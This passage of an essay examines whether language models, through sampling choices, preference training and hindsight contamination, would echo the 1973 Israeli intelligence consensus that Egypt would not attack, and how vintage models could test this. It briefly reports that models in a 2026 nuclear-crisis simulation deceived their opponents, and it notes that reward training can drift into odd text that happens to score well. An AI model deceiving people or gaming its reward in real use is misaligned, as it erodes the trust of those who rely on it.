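This looks like a response to evidence about Egypt, but it could equally be a response to evidence about the author, since the remark is typical of people who expect war.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, the minority answer appears about one time in ten, and a user who asks twenty times has an 88 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it always takes the most likely token, the user never sees the minority answer. Two common settings lie between these extremes. *Temperature* (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. *Top-p* keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of p. With p at 0.9, a popular value, the software would keep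 "no" and discard "yes", so users would see only the majority view even though the base model gave the minority view its proper share of the probability.

Longer answers have more room for minority opinion. The most likely paragraph about Egypt may call an attack improbable and then explain why it could happen anyway, as the American estimate of May 1973 did. In that case, even software that always picks the most likely token could include those doubts.

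### How ratings sharpen the split

A common kind of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function that predicts their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, because otherwise the model may drift into odd text that happens to score well. The algorithm then tries to maximize

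average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to some question, and π(y) is the adjusted model's probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the adjusted model's answers. It is zero if the two models agree, and β determines how much a difference costs. The best π follows in three steps:

1. Written out, the objective is the sum over all answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], where r(y) is the reward for answer y and the probabilities π(y) add up to 1.
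2. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The expression in square brackets must therefore have the same value for every answer.
3. Solving for π(y) gives π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this formula and infers that the penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few answers, because every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is mathematically correct, but a probability above zero can still be far too small for anyone to notice.

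If both answers earn the same reward, the formula returns the base model's split of 90 to 10. Something in the ratings has to favour the majority answer before the split can sharpen. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. They base this on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. Since a base model gives familiar text a high probability, they write the reward as

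r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real merit of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They add a noise term, which depends only on the question and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one. When answers tie on merit, training changes their relative probabilities only through this power. Forecasts often tie in this way because raters can't yet check them. In the summer of 1973, nobody could check whether Egypt would attack in October, so a well-written "no" and a well-written "yes" might have tied on everything a rater could assess.

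If the base split is 90 to 10 and the power is 2, the minority share falls from 10 percent to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2 percent.

| Power | Share of the minority answer | Chance of seeing it in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 3% |

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that, in 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The odds of this preference rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 for each standard deviation of difference in typicality, depending on which of two base models' probabilities were used to measure typicality. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

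These estimates are better evidence of the bias's direction than of how much it affects a model. The test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, not the 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 into the formula. Even a power of 1.06 can matter when comparing long answers, because their probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude. But the data do not show that post-training squares or cubes any group's share of opinion.

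Raters may also favour the consensus because they share it. In the formula, this preference would be part of r_true, since the raters would regard it as a judgement of merit. A bonus of 2.2β for "no" would multiply its odds by nine, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, the same effect as squaring them. Imanov and colleagues trained their model on preferences that could work this way, since they asked experts to judge military plans partly by their adherence to doctrine. An equal bonus for "yes" would bring the two answers level, so whether reward training favours the majority here depends on which answer the raters prefer.

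Some developers leave out the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to maximizing average reward. If one answer receives slightly more reward than another, the model maximizes its average by always giving the first. A penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so the result depends on how carefully the developer tunes β.

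### What post-training does to measured diversity

Comparing a base model with the assistants built from it is the cleanest way to find out whether training amplifies a split in opinion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the version from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

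The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, kept 38 percent of the base model's diversity. The Instruct version, which answers directly, kept 34 percent. The stages contributed very differently:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 points | −38 points |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |

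Typicality bias can't be the main explanation for the Think version, because nearly all of its loss of diversity came before any training on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues point instead to the example answers, which came from just two other models that had been through post-training themselves and may have passed on some of its effects. The Instruct version, whose examples came from a wider range of sources, lost less at that stage and more from preference training. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the diversity on average, so the pressure of average reward was evidently mild in their case.

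Two of the tasks bear indirectly on minority opinion. The diversity of the Think version's answers fell by 78 percent on conversations about contested values and by 79 percent on questions that invite popular misconceptions. But in a separate test of whether answers contradict each other, its answers on contested values still did so fairly often. This could mean that several positions survived or that the model was incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell which. The Instruct version became more uniform in position as well as in phrasing.

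On many tasks, word choice stayed as varied as before or became more varied, while the meanings became more similar. This could easily mislead an intelligence analyst who puts the same question to a model five times, because the five answers would look like separate pieces of work but might all contain the same judgement.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports narrowing too strong for the typicality formula to explain by itself. It examines prompts on which a model should choose every option equally often. The models returned the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option's log-probability was more than 14 units above its rival's, making it over a million times as likely. If a base model had favoured one option by 55 to 45, the formula would have to raise its probabilities to a power of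 about 70 to produce such a gap. The same models could describe the distribution they failed to produce, which matters for prompts that ask for several answers with their probabilities.

*PRISM* (October 2026), which proposes a training method to restore variety, describes post-trained models as still concentrating on a small set of familiar answers. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give answers more varied than the target they should match. A user who wants to know whether a particular assistant has lost the minority view therefore has to test that assistant.

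### Whether different models give the same answer

An agency could try consulting several models to avoid the habits of any one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much this would help. They gave more than 70 models 100 real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They reported 25 of the models in detail. They compared responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones.

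The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity if their training overlaps.

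A re-examination published last month, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), suggests that these figures overstate convergence. The original study compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, and any two sensible answers to one question will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of them also had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

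Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the content of the study's best-known example, metaphors about time. Of 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, as did 90.2 percent of 2,150 responses from the original study's collection. The remaining responses contained many rarer images, including thieves, sculptors and glaciers, as expected if models usually give one dominant answer and occasionally give alternatives. The rarer images came largely from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river.

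Neither study establishes how often people would choose the river. It is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that used it 80 percent of the time might just be copying human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey but suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Without a human baseline, these studies show that models favour the same answer, but not that training made them favour it more than their sources did. The comparison between Olmo 3's base model and its assistants is better evidence of amplification.

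### Models in geopolitical simulations

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) tested models on choices that are closer to decisions about war than metaphors are. It used four simulations that American universities had run with graduate students. These covered the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States, which had only one round. In each round, a group of students playing a country or organization made one economic, one security and one political choice from lists of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, then received the same briefings and options.

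The models' choices matched the students' in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Picking at random from three to six options would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models matched the students about as often as random picks would. The published prompt may explain part of this, since it requires a model to choose for every country and both rounds in a single reply, whereas the students discussed the first-round results before starting the second.

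Agreement among the six models was moderate. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41, or 0.39 with the students included. Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models share training patterns that differ from human judgement, but a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence for this. Six models with a common conception would also presumably have agreed more often than an alpha of 0.41 indicates.

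The models' reasons were more alike than their choices. Stability and de-escalation formed the leading theme in 34 to 38 percent of every model's explanations, and Solopova and colleagues found little adversarial reasoning. They conclude that such models may fail to represent leaders who think in terms of power. Sadat would be a good example, since the existing stability worked against him and he chose a war he did not expect to win outright. But the category they call de-escalation also includes deterrence and the balance of power, which don't indicate a peaceful outlook, and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Solopova and colleagues also cite a 2026 simulation of nuclear crises by Kenneth Payne in which leading models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents believed. The prompt and the role evidently have a large effect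 on how models reason.

Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer who taught analytic methods, reviewed Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* under the same title for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (Barnes, 2026). He adopts Weatherby's description of model output as kitsch, "familiar forms endlessly recycled", and connects it with the work of Richards Heuer, the CIA's best-known writer on the psychology of analysis. Heuer warned that mental models resist change once they have formed. Barnes thinks language models make this worse by reproducing the biases of their training text until alternatives become harder to imagine.

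Barnes argues from experience as a practitioner and gives no measurements, but the results for Olmo 3, where wording varied while meaning narrowed, fit his description rather well. He would keep models away from final estimates but still let them help with brainstorming and challenging assumptions. That advice makes sense only if a model retains unfamiliar hypotheses, and the rare metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues counted suggest that it sometimes does.

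### When the majority beats the experts

There is a serious argument that narrowing is often an improvement, because the majority of a group can be right more often than any of its members. *Transcendence*, a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, demonstrated this with chess. The researchers trained small models on Lichess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules. Models trained with a ceiling of 1000 or 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

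The model outperformed the best players it was trained on only at a temperature close to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which samples in proportion to its experts' average can never beat the best of them, since its expected score is the average of theirs. At very low temperature, the model always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes in the same position, so no single mistake gets as many votes as the good move. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions in which an individual player might have blundered badly.

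Later measurements on Olmo 3 show the same pattern in school mathematics. Nearly every version of the model solved 94 to 97 percent of the problems in a standard set at least once in sixteen attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56 percent and the Think version 93 percent. The base model could already produce the correct answers, and post-training made it produce them reliably. Some of the diversity that Karouzos and colleagues saw disappear was therefore mistakes. On one set of programming problems, they attribute only 38 percent of the loss to reduced variety among correct answers.

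This suggests that a model trained on the assessments of hundreds of analysts in 1973 might have cancelled out their errors and predicted the war, but only if those errors were independent.

### Why a shared source defeats the vote

The Marquis de Condorcet published the arithmetic in 1785. If 101 experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 instead rely on one report that is right 60 percent of the time, they all give the same answer, and their unanimous answer is no more likely to be right than a single expert's.

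Partial dependence is enough to do the damage. Once 51 of the experts rely on the same report, the other 50 can't outvote them, and the majority's accuracy stays at 60 percent. If just 25 rely on it and the remaining 76 judge independently, the majority's accuracy is about 65 percent. When the report is wrong, those 25 all vote for the wrong answer, and the independent experts seldom cast enough correct votes to outweigh them.

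Many of the judgements made in 1973 depended on one another or on the same evidence. Much of the Israeli concept rested on what one agent had reported about Egyptian thinking. Some senior American estimators accepted Israeli judgements uncritically, and both countries' analysts had drawn the same lesson from the 1967 war. An estimate that Egypt will not attack gives other analysts a reason to write the same, whereas a chess player's blunder gives other players no reason to repeat it in the same position.

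In the chess experiment, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. A vote removes errors that differ from player to player but keeps any that the players share.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result: if each expert knows one field and guesses at random elsewhere, a model at low temperature can outperform all of them. The random guesses are spread across the possible answers, while the specialist's knowledge favors the right one. With two possible answers, one specialist who knows the truth and nine experts who guess give the right answer an average share of 55 percent, enough for the model to favor it. But analysts with a conception do not guess at random outside their field. If the other nine all answer that Egypt will not attack, the specialist's answer has a share of 10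 percent, and sharpening by a power of 2 cuts it to 1.2 percent. Roger Merrick, the State Department's dissenter of May 1973, was in roughly this position.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single expert. If a shared theory leaves each of the 101 experts only 40 percent likely to be right about a particular war, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Polling several language models has the same problem, because models that learned from the same estimates would repeat the same judgement.

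## Tests with models that have read only the text of their time

The most direct way to test how a model would have judged the situation in September 1973 is to give it that month's reports and ask whether Egypt will attack. A present-day model's answer proves little, because its training text includes the post-mortems. If it predicts war, it may have reasoned from the reports, or it may have recognised the month and recalled what followed. This problem is called *hindsight contamination*, and it spoils a test of foresight when the model has learned the outcome from its training text.

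### ChatGPT as an intelligence analyst

Researchers tried the experiment with ChatGPT in 2023, around the 1973 war's fiftieth anniversary, and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Yom Kippur War* describes the results. They ran about ten simulations each of Pearl Harbor, October 1973, and an invented missile launch from Syria in 2014. They removed the real names, set the reports in an imaginary world, and gave them to ChatGPT in stages, asking for its assessment as they went.

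ChatGPT's assessment of the material from the eve of the war was "relatively alarming". It rated war as increasingly likely and recommended immediate defensive measures, though it did not predict war for the next day. Its answers also flagged reports that contradicted an expert's evaluation. When the researchers gave it reassuring information, it rated war as less likely, even if the expert in the scenario was an alarmist.

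The institute concludes that ChatGPT has an advantage over human analysts, who form a conception and then overlook what contradicts it. It argues that the system can test a different concept in each simulation "without preconceived notions". This is partly plausible, because a model's output usually follows whatever theory its prompt supplies, which could help an analyst see how the same reports look under a rival theory. But the model may still default to a particular conception when the prompt doesn't supply one, and the institute warns that the system may get "stuck" in familiar patterns.

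The imaginary world also disguises the 1973 war poorly. To reproduce the same problem, it needs a strong state holding captured land, two neighbours massing troops, and an exercise that might explain the troops' presence, and few wars fit that description. The researchers varied the simulations partly to test ChatGPT's familiarity with the events, but the article reports no result for this.

Evidence from finance suggests that removing names often fails to hide a company's identity. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) blanked out company names in transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. GPT-4 still identified the company 70 percent of the time, and 61 percent of the time when they also blanked out its products. Longer extracts made identification easier. In another test they removed all years and months, and the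 model's guesses at the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year.

Even if ChatGPT had not recognised the war, its training data would have included decades of advice to treat a large exercise near a border as possible cover for an attack, much of it prompted by the 1973 war. The article also doesn't report testing the model on a false alarm. ChatGPT might have raised the same alarm over the reports of May 1973, when Marwan's warning of war proved wrong.

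### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore later events is much simpler than training one only on earlier text, but it does not always work. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, the opening sections of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The prompt told it to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8 percent of its answers, compared with 12.2 percent without the instruction.

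The less obvious leaks matter more for a forecast of war. Llama 2 mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0 percent of its predictions for 2020, compared with 2.2 percent of its predictions for 2019 from the previous year's calls. A prediction that mentions the risk of "a disease outbreak" looks like foresight. In a test on 1973, a similar leak would somewhat raise the predicted probability of war without any mention of the Yom Kippur War. ChatGPT produced roughly this result for the institute.

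Better prompts help a model answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, while telling it that its knowledge ended in or before the year of the event, so the correct answer was always "no". A plain instruction succeeded 72 percent of the time on average, and the rate rose to about 90 percent when the model first had to state its cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates.

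It is easier for a model to deny that an event has occurred than to reason as if it had never heard of it. Asai and colleagues also used counterfactual questions, whose answers depend on later events without naming them. The same combination of prompts raised the success rate on these questions from 39 to 59 percent for Llama 3.3, from 51 to 66 percent for GPT-4o and from 62 to 70 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its rate to 25 percent, perhaps because the reasoning reintroduced later facts. It made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, the newest of the three, so this problem may not affect every model. But a question about Egypt's intentions in September 1973 is also counterfactual in this sense, and a failure rate of 30 percent or more would make the answers useless as evidence of foresight.

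Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight, because the model's internal numbers already encode it. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget that war followed.

Models trained on modern text carry over its assumptions and style as well as its facts. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates a text's date placed most of the continuations near the present, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples of the period's prose. Further training on period passages worked much better, but experts still picked the authentic passage out of four 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude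 that simulating the past reliably may require pretraining on period text.

### Training on old text alone

A *vintage model*, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans, is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a vintage model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In April, it was the largest vintage model its makers knew of.

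*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text ending in 1913. The paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that Göttlich and colleagues trained on 80 billion tokens, with text cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946.

A corpus from the right period can still leave out the people whose opinions matter. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century, so a model trained on it has read very little of what diplomats and journalists wrote in 1913. Göttlich and colleagues repeat a related warning that such models depend on which archives survived and were digitised, and on which languages dominate them. A model meant to represent 1973 but trained mainly on English-language books would have missed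 much of the Israeli and Egyptian debate, including evidence of whether published opinion favoured the concept.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, cautions that a model of a period's texts may not be a model of how their writers thought. This matters less here than it would for a historian, because the argument concerns what a model learns from expert writing, whatever the experts privately thought.

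In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models with later cutoffs, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. To check whether text from after the cutoff had leaked into training, they gave each model a list of three successive American presidents and asked for the next. No model produced the right answer for an election after its cutoff. Models with cutoffs from 2005 to 2009 produced "George W." for the elections of 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024.

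That is good evidence against leakage, but it also shows how a vintage model's forecasts can be misread. When a weak model repeats a familiar name, readers may mistake the repetition for a conception, even though no theory about the future lies behind it.

### Surprisal before and after the cutoff

Most of the published measurements of how vintage models respond to later events use *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable a model finds a given text. The surprisal of a text is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Longer texts have higher surprisal, so researchers divide by length:

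bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / length of the text in bytes

An English letter takes up one byte. Luo and colleagues tested models on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a short lead-in and scored only the description and the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 40% |
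| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 41% |

These are the base models. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. Over a 60-letter description, TypewriterLM's increase adds up to about 22 bits, which makes the average later description more than four million times less probable than the average earlier one.

Luo and colleagues checked whether descriptions of later events are harder to predict by running the same test on Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. Its surprisal stayed roughly flat across the centuries and fell slightly for recent decades, so the rise in the vintage models reflects what they had not read. Llama's surprisal also jumps by 42 percent after its own cutoff, but only 38 events fall there. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise when they ran talkie on nearly 5,000 entries from the *New York Times* feature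 "On This Day". The rise was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

This shows that the cutoffs mostly work. It does not show whether a model rated an event as likely, because surprisal depends on the wording as well as the news. A description of the Suez crossing that names Anwar Sadat would have high surprisal for a model whose training text never included the name, even if the model rated a war over the canal as quite likely.

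Comparing two sentences with nearly the same words would remove some of this effect. A researcher could measure the probability of "Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973" and of "Egypt did not attack Israel in October 1973". But people rarely write about wars that fail to happen, and a model learns that habit too. The ratio between the two sentences is roughly

(odds of war) × (how much more often people write about a war than about its absence)

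If a model's training text supports a 10 percent chance of war, but people write about a war fifty times as often as about its absence, the model will assign a sentence reporting war 5.6 times the probability of a sentence denying it. Wikipedia's timelines can't correct for this because they list only things that happened. A valid test has to require a forecast and include occasions when nothing happened.

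### What vintage models answer about coming wars

The forecasts reported so far are anecdotes. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had had enough of fighting. Its answer then described "smouldering animosities" in Europe, named possible flashpoints between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia, and said that a spark might set off a conflagration at any moment.

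This resembles the American estimate of May 1973, which also put a reassuring judgement before the reasons to doubt it. A reader who took only the conclusion would have been wrong. Both flashpoints later led to war, when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy attacked Yugoslavia in 1941.

A different user got a different answer. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that in this user's test, talkie predicted that another world war would come in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. A model that samples from divided opinion would be expected to give conflicting answers, but an experimenter would need hundreds of answers, with the same wording and settings, to estimate the split.

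The only account of Ranke-4B's answers is second-hand. A forum comment, *On what data is it trained?*, quotes the project's statement that its 1913 model, when asked about the gravest dangers to peace, names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions, as the newspapers of the time did. Because the question presupposes that peace is in danger, the answer doesn't show what probability the model would have given to a war in 1914.

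Such questions also need to state the date. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, wrote on social media that the model is basically unaware of its own cutoff. Its corpus covers many decades, so unless the prompt says that it is December 1930, an answer about "the next war" could reflect opinion from any of those decades.

### Leaks, modern teachers and small models

Leaks of later text affect talkie's answers unevenly. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version of talkie clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the current one has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information may have influenced which flashpoints talkie named. It can hardly explain the answer that no second world war was coming, so that answer is better evidence of what the old text contained.

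Modern text can enter a corpus of old documents in many ways, such as through a reprint's new introduction or a wrong date in a library's records. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to a source that dated some long-running publications by the year the series began. As a result, TypewriterLM was trained on a later volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that started in 1789, and an early version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A corpus for 1973 would have the same problem with yearbooks and journals. It would also include government volumes that reprint documents from 1973 with editors' notes written decades later.

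In their formal test, Luo and colleagues found that no vintage model gave a correct year and correct details for more than 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models did poorly on earlier events too. By the same standard, TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff and talkie 34.5 percent. A model that can't recall most of what it has read will not reveal most of its leaks either. (The test may also be harsh on them, since Wikipedia's editors chose the events for their importance today, and some may have received little attention at the time.)

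Post-training also introduces modern influences. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judge its answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic in some ways, and one early version spoke in listicles after the process. Since raters' preferences can shift a model's split of opinion, some of talkie's balanced tone about the next war may reflect 2026 rather than 1930.

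Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". But modern models still helped select the examples, and Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions.

The models' size limits what anyone can conclude from their mistakes. When Levine and colleagues gave vintage models examples of Python code to learn from, the models correctly wrote only single-line programs or small changes to the examples. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 words, while the American post-mortem staff of 1973 reviewed thousands of raw reports. If such a model missed a warning on page 40, the most likely reason would be that it could not take in that much text.

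Training text is scarce and often garbled. According to Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learns only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70 percent. They estimate that they could gather over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be enough to repeat the Israel Democracy Institute's exercise, but with events after 1930.

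### A war that began after the training ended

Researchers can avoid hindsight without a vintage model by testing a present-day model on events it has not read about. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, did this with the war that began in the Middle East at the end of February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the Israeli-American strikes, and 6 March, and gave models the news available up to each one. In all, they asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check and 5 open ones.

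Li and colleagues report that the models often focused on military commitments, deterrence and supplies rather than political rhetoric, and that some expected escalation before the fighting started. They were less reliable on political signals and on situations with many actors. They at first expected the war to be contained quickly, but came to expect a longer, more entrenched conflict as reports came in. The models may have picked up their early optimism from a prevailing view, but the later change suggests that it was not fixed.

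This experiment comes closest to testing a present-day concept, but it was not intended as a forecasting benchmark. All 11 moments come from a crisis that became a war, so a model that always predicted escalation would have done well. The moments were also chosen partly from interviews with five people in the region about what they remembered most vividly, which favours dramatic days.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this sort of selection matters because news reports mostly cover things that happen. Questions that researchers derive from the news after the event therefore often give away their answers. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers could use these shortcuts to answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. They add that a developer's stated cutoff is only a guideline. GPT-4o denied knowing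 about a November 2023 summit, but gave its date after a prompt stated that the model's knowledge extended to that month.

### Designing a test for October 1973

Settling the question for 1973 could be possible with a capable model whose training text stops in mid-September of that year. The text should include newspapers, journals and speeches in English, Hebrew and Arabic. It is harder to obtain than the text for talkie, whose makers chose a 1930 cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Post-training should use examples and judges from the period, as Levine and colleagues hope to do with their vintage models.

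The experimenters can't use the same model for the earlier false alarms, because its training text runs to September 1973 and would show that May 1973 had passed quietly. They need versions with earlier cutoffs, including one from the end of 1970, before Sadat's "year of decision", and one from March 1973, before Marwan's warning about May. He et al. have shown that a series of models with yearly cutoffs is feasible, although their models are small.

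Each version of the model should receive a dossier of the reports that reached analysts after its cutoff. The dossier should contain everything that reached a given office in a fixed period, because someone who knows about the war will be tempted to pick the reports that pointed to it. It should therefore include the report of 3 October in which a Syrian officer called the build-up defensive. A modern search engine should not choose the documents, because later events can affect its results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute still featured prominently in them. Declassification can also skew the selection, because archives have had more reason to release papers on October 1973 than on a month when nothing happened. An intelligence agency with complete files could run a fairer test than any outside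 researcher.

The prompt should state the date and ask for the probability that Egypt will launch a major attack across the Suez Canal within two weeks. The experimenters should use the same wording for every two-week period from January 1971 and mix in questions about other pairs of hostile states, so that the wording gives no hint. They should ask each question many times and report the spread of answers as well as the average.

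A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. There were 72 fortnights between the start of 1971 and the war. Suppose that alarming reports arrived in ten of the quiet ones.

| Forecaster | October 1973 | Ten false alarms | Other fortnights | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
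| Never expects war | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.014 |
| Alarmed by every build-up | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.052 |
| Tells them apart | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0.008 |

A forecaster who never expects war gets a better average score than one who is always alarmed, but would have left Israel unprepared. The experimenters should therefore report the October forecast and the false alarms separately, rather than only the average score.

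Running the model without a dossier would show what it had absorbed from its training text, which tests the premises about the text and about training. Adding the dossier would test whether evidence changes its estimate of the probability of war. A third run could remove every official assessment from the dossier and leave only the raw reports. If the estimate then rose sharply, the earlier reassurance had come from the analysts' writing in the prompt and not from the model's training.

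Two controls would help in interpreting the results. The first is a "modern twin" of the 1973 model, like the one Levine and colleagues built for talkie, with the same design but trained on web text. Comparing the two models' forecasts from the same dossiers would show roughly how much hindsight helps, although the twin would also benefit from cleaner text. The second control is to add a report that Egyptian tanks have already crossed the canal. If a model's forecast doesn't change after that, the model has failed to understand the dossier, and its low estimate of the risk of war in October would not be evidence of a conception.

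For a model that passes this check, the comparison between May and October 1973 is the most informative:

| May forecast | October forecast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | It repeats the concept |
| Low | High | The evidence overcame the prevailing view |
| High | High | Any build-up alarms it |
| High | Low | The quiet May taught it to discount warnings |

The last result would resemble what happened to Israel's leaders, whose confidence in Zeira grew after May.

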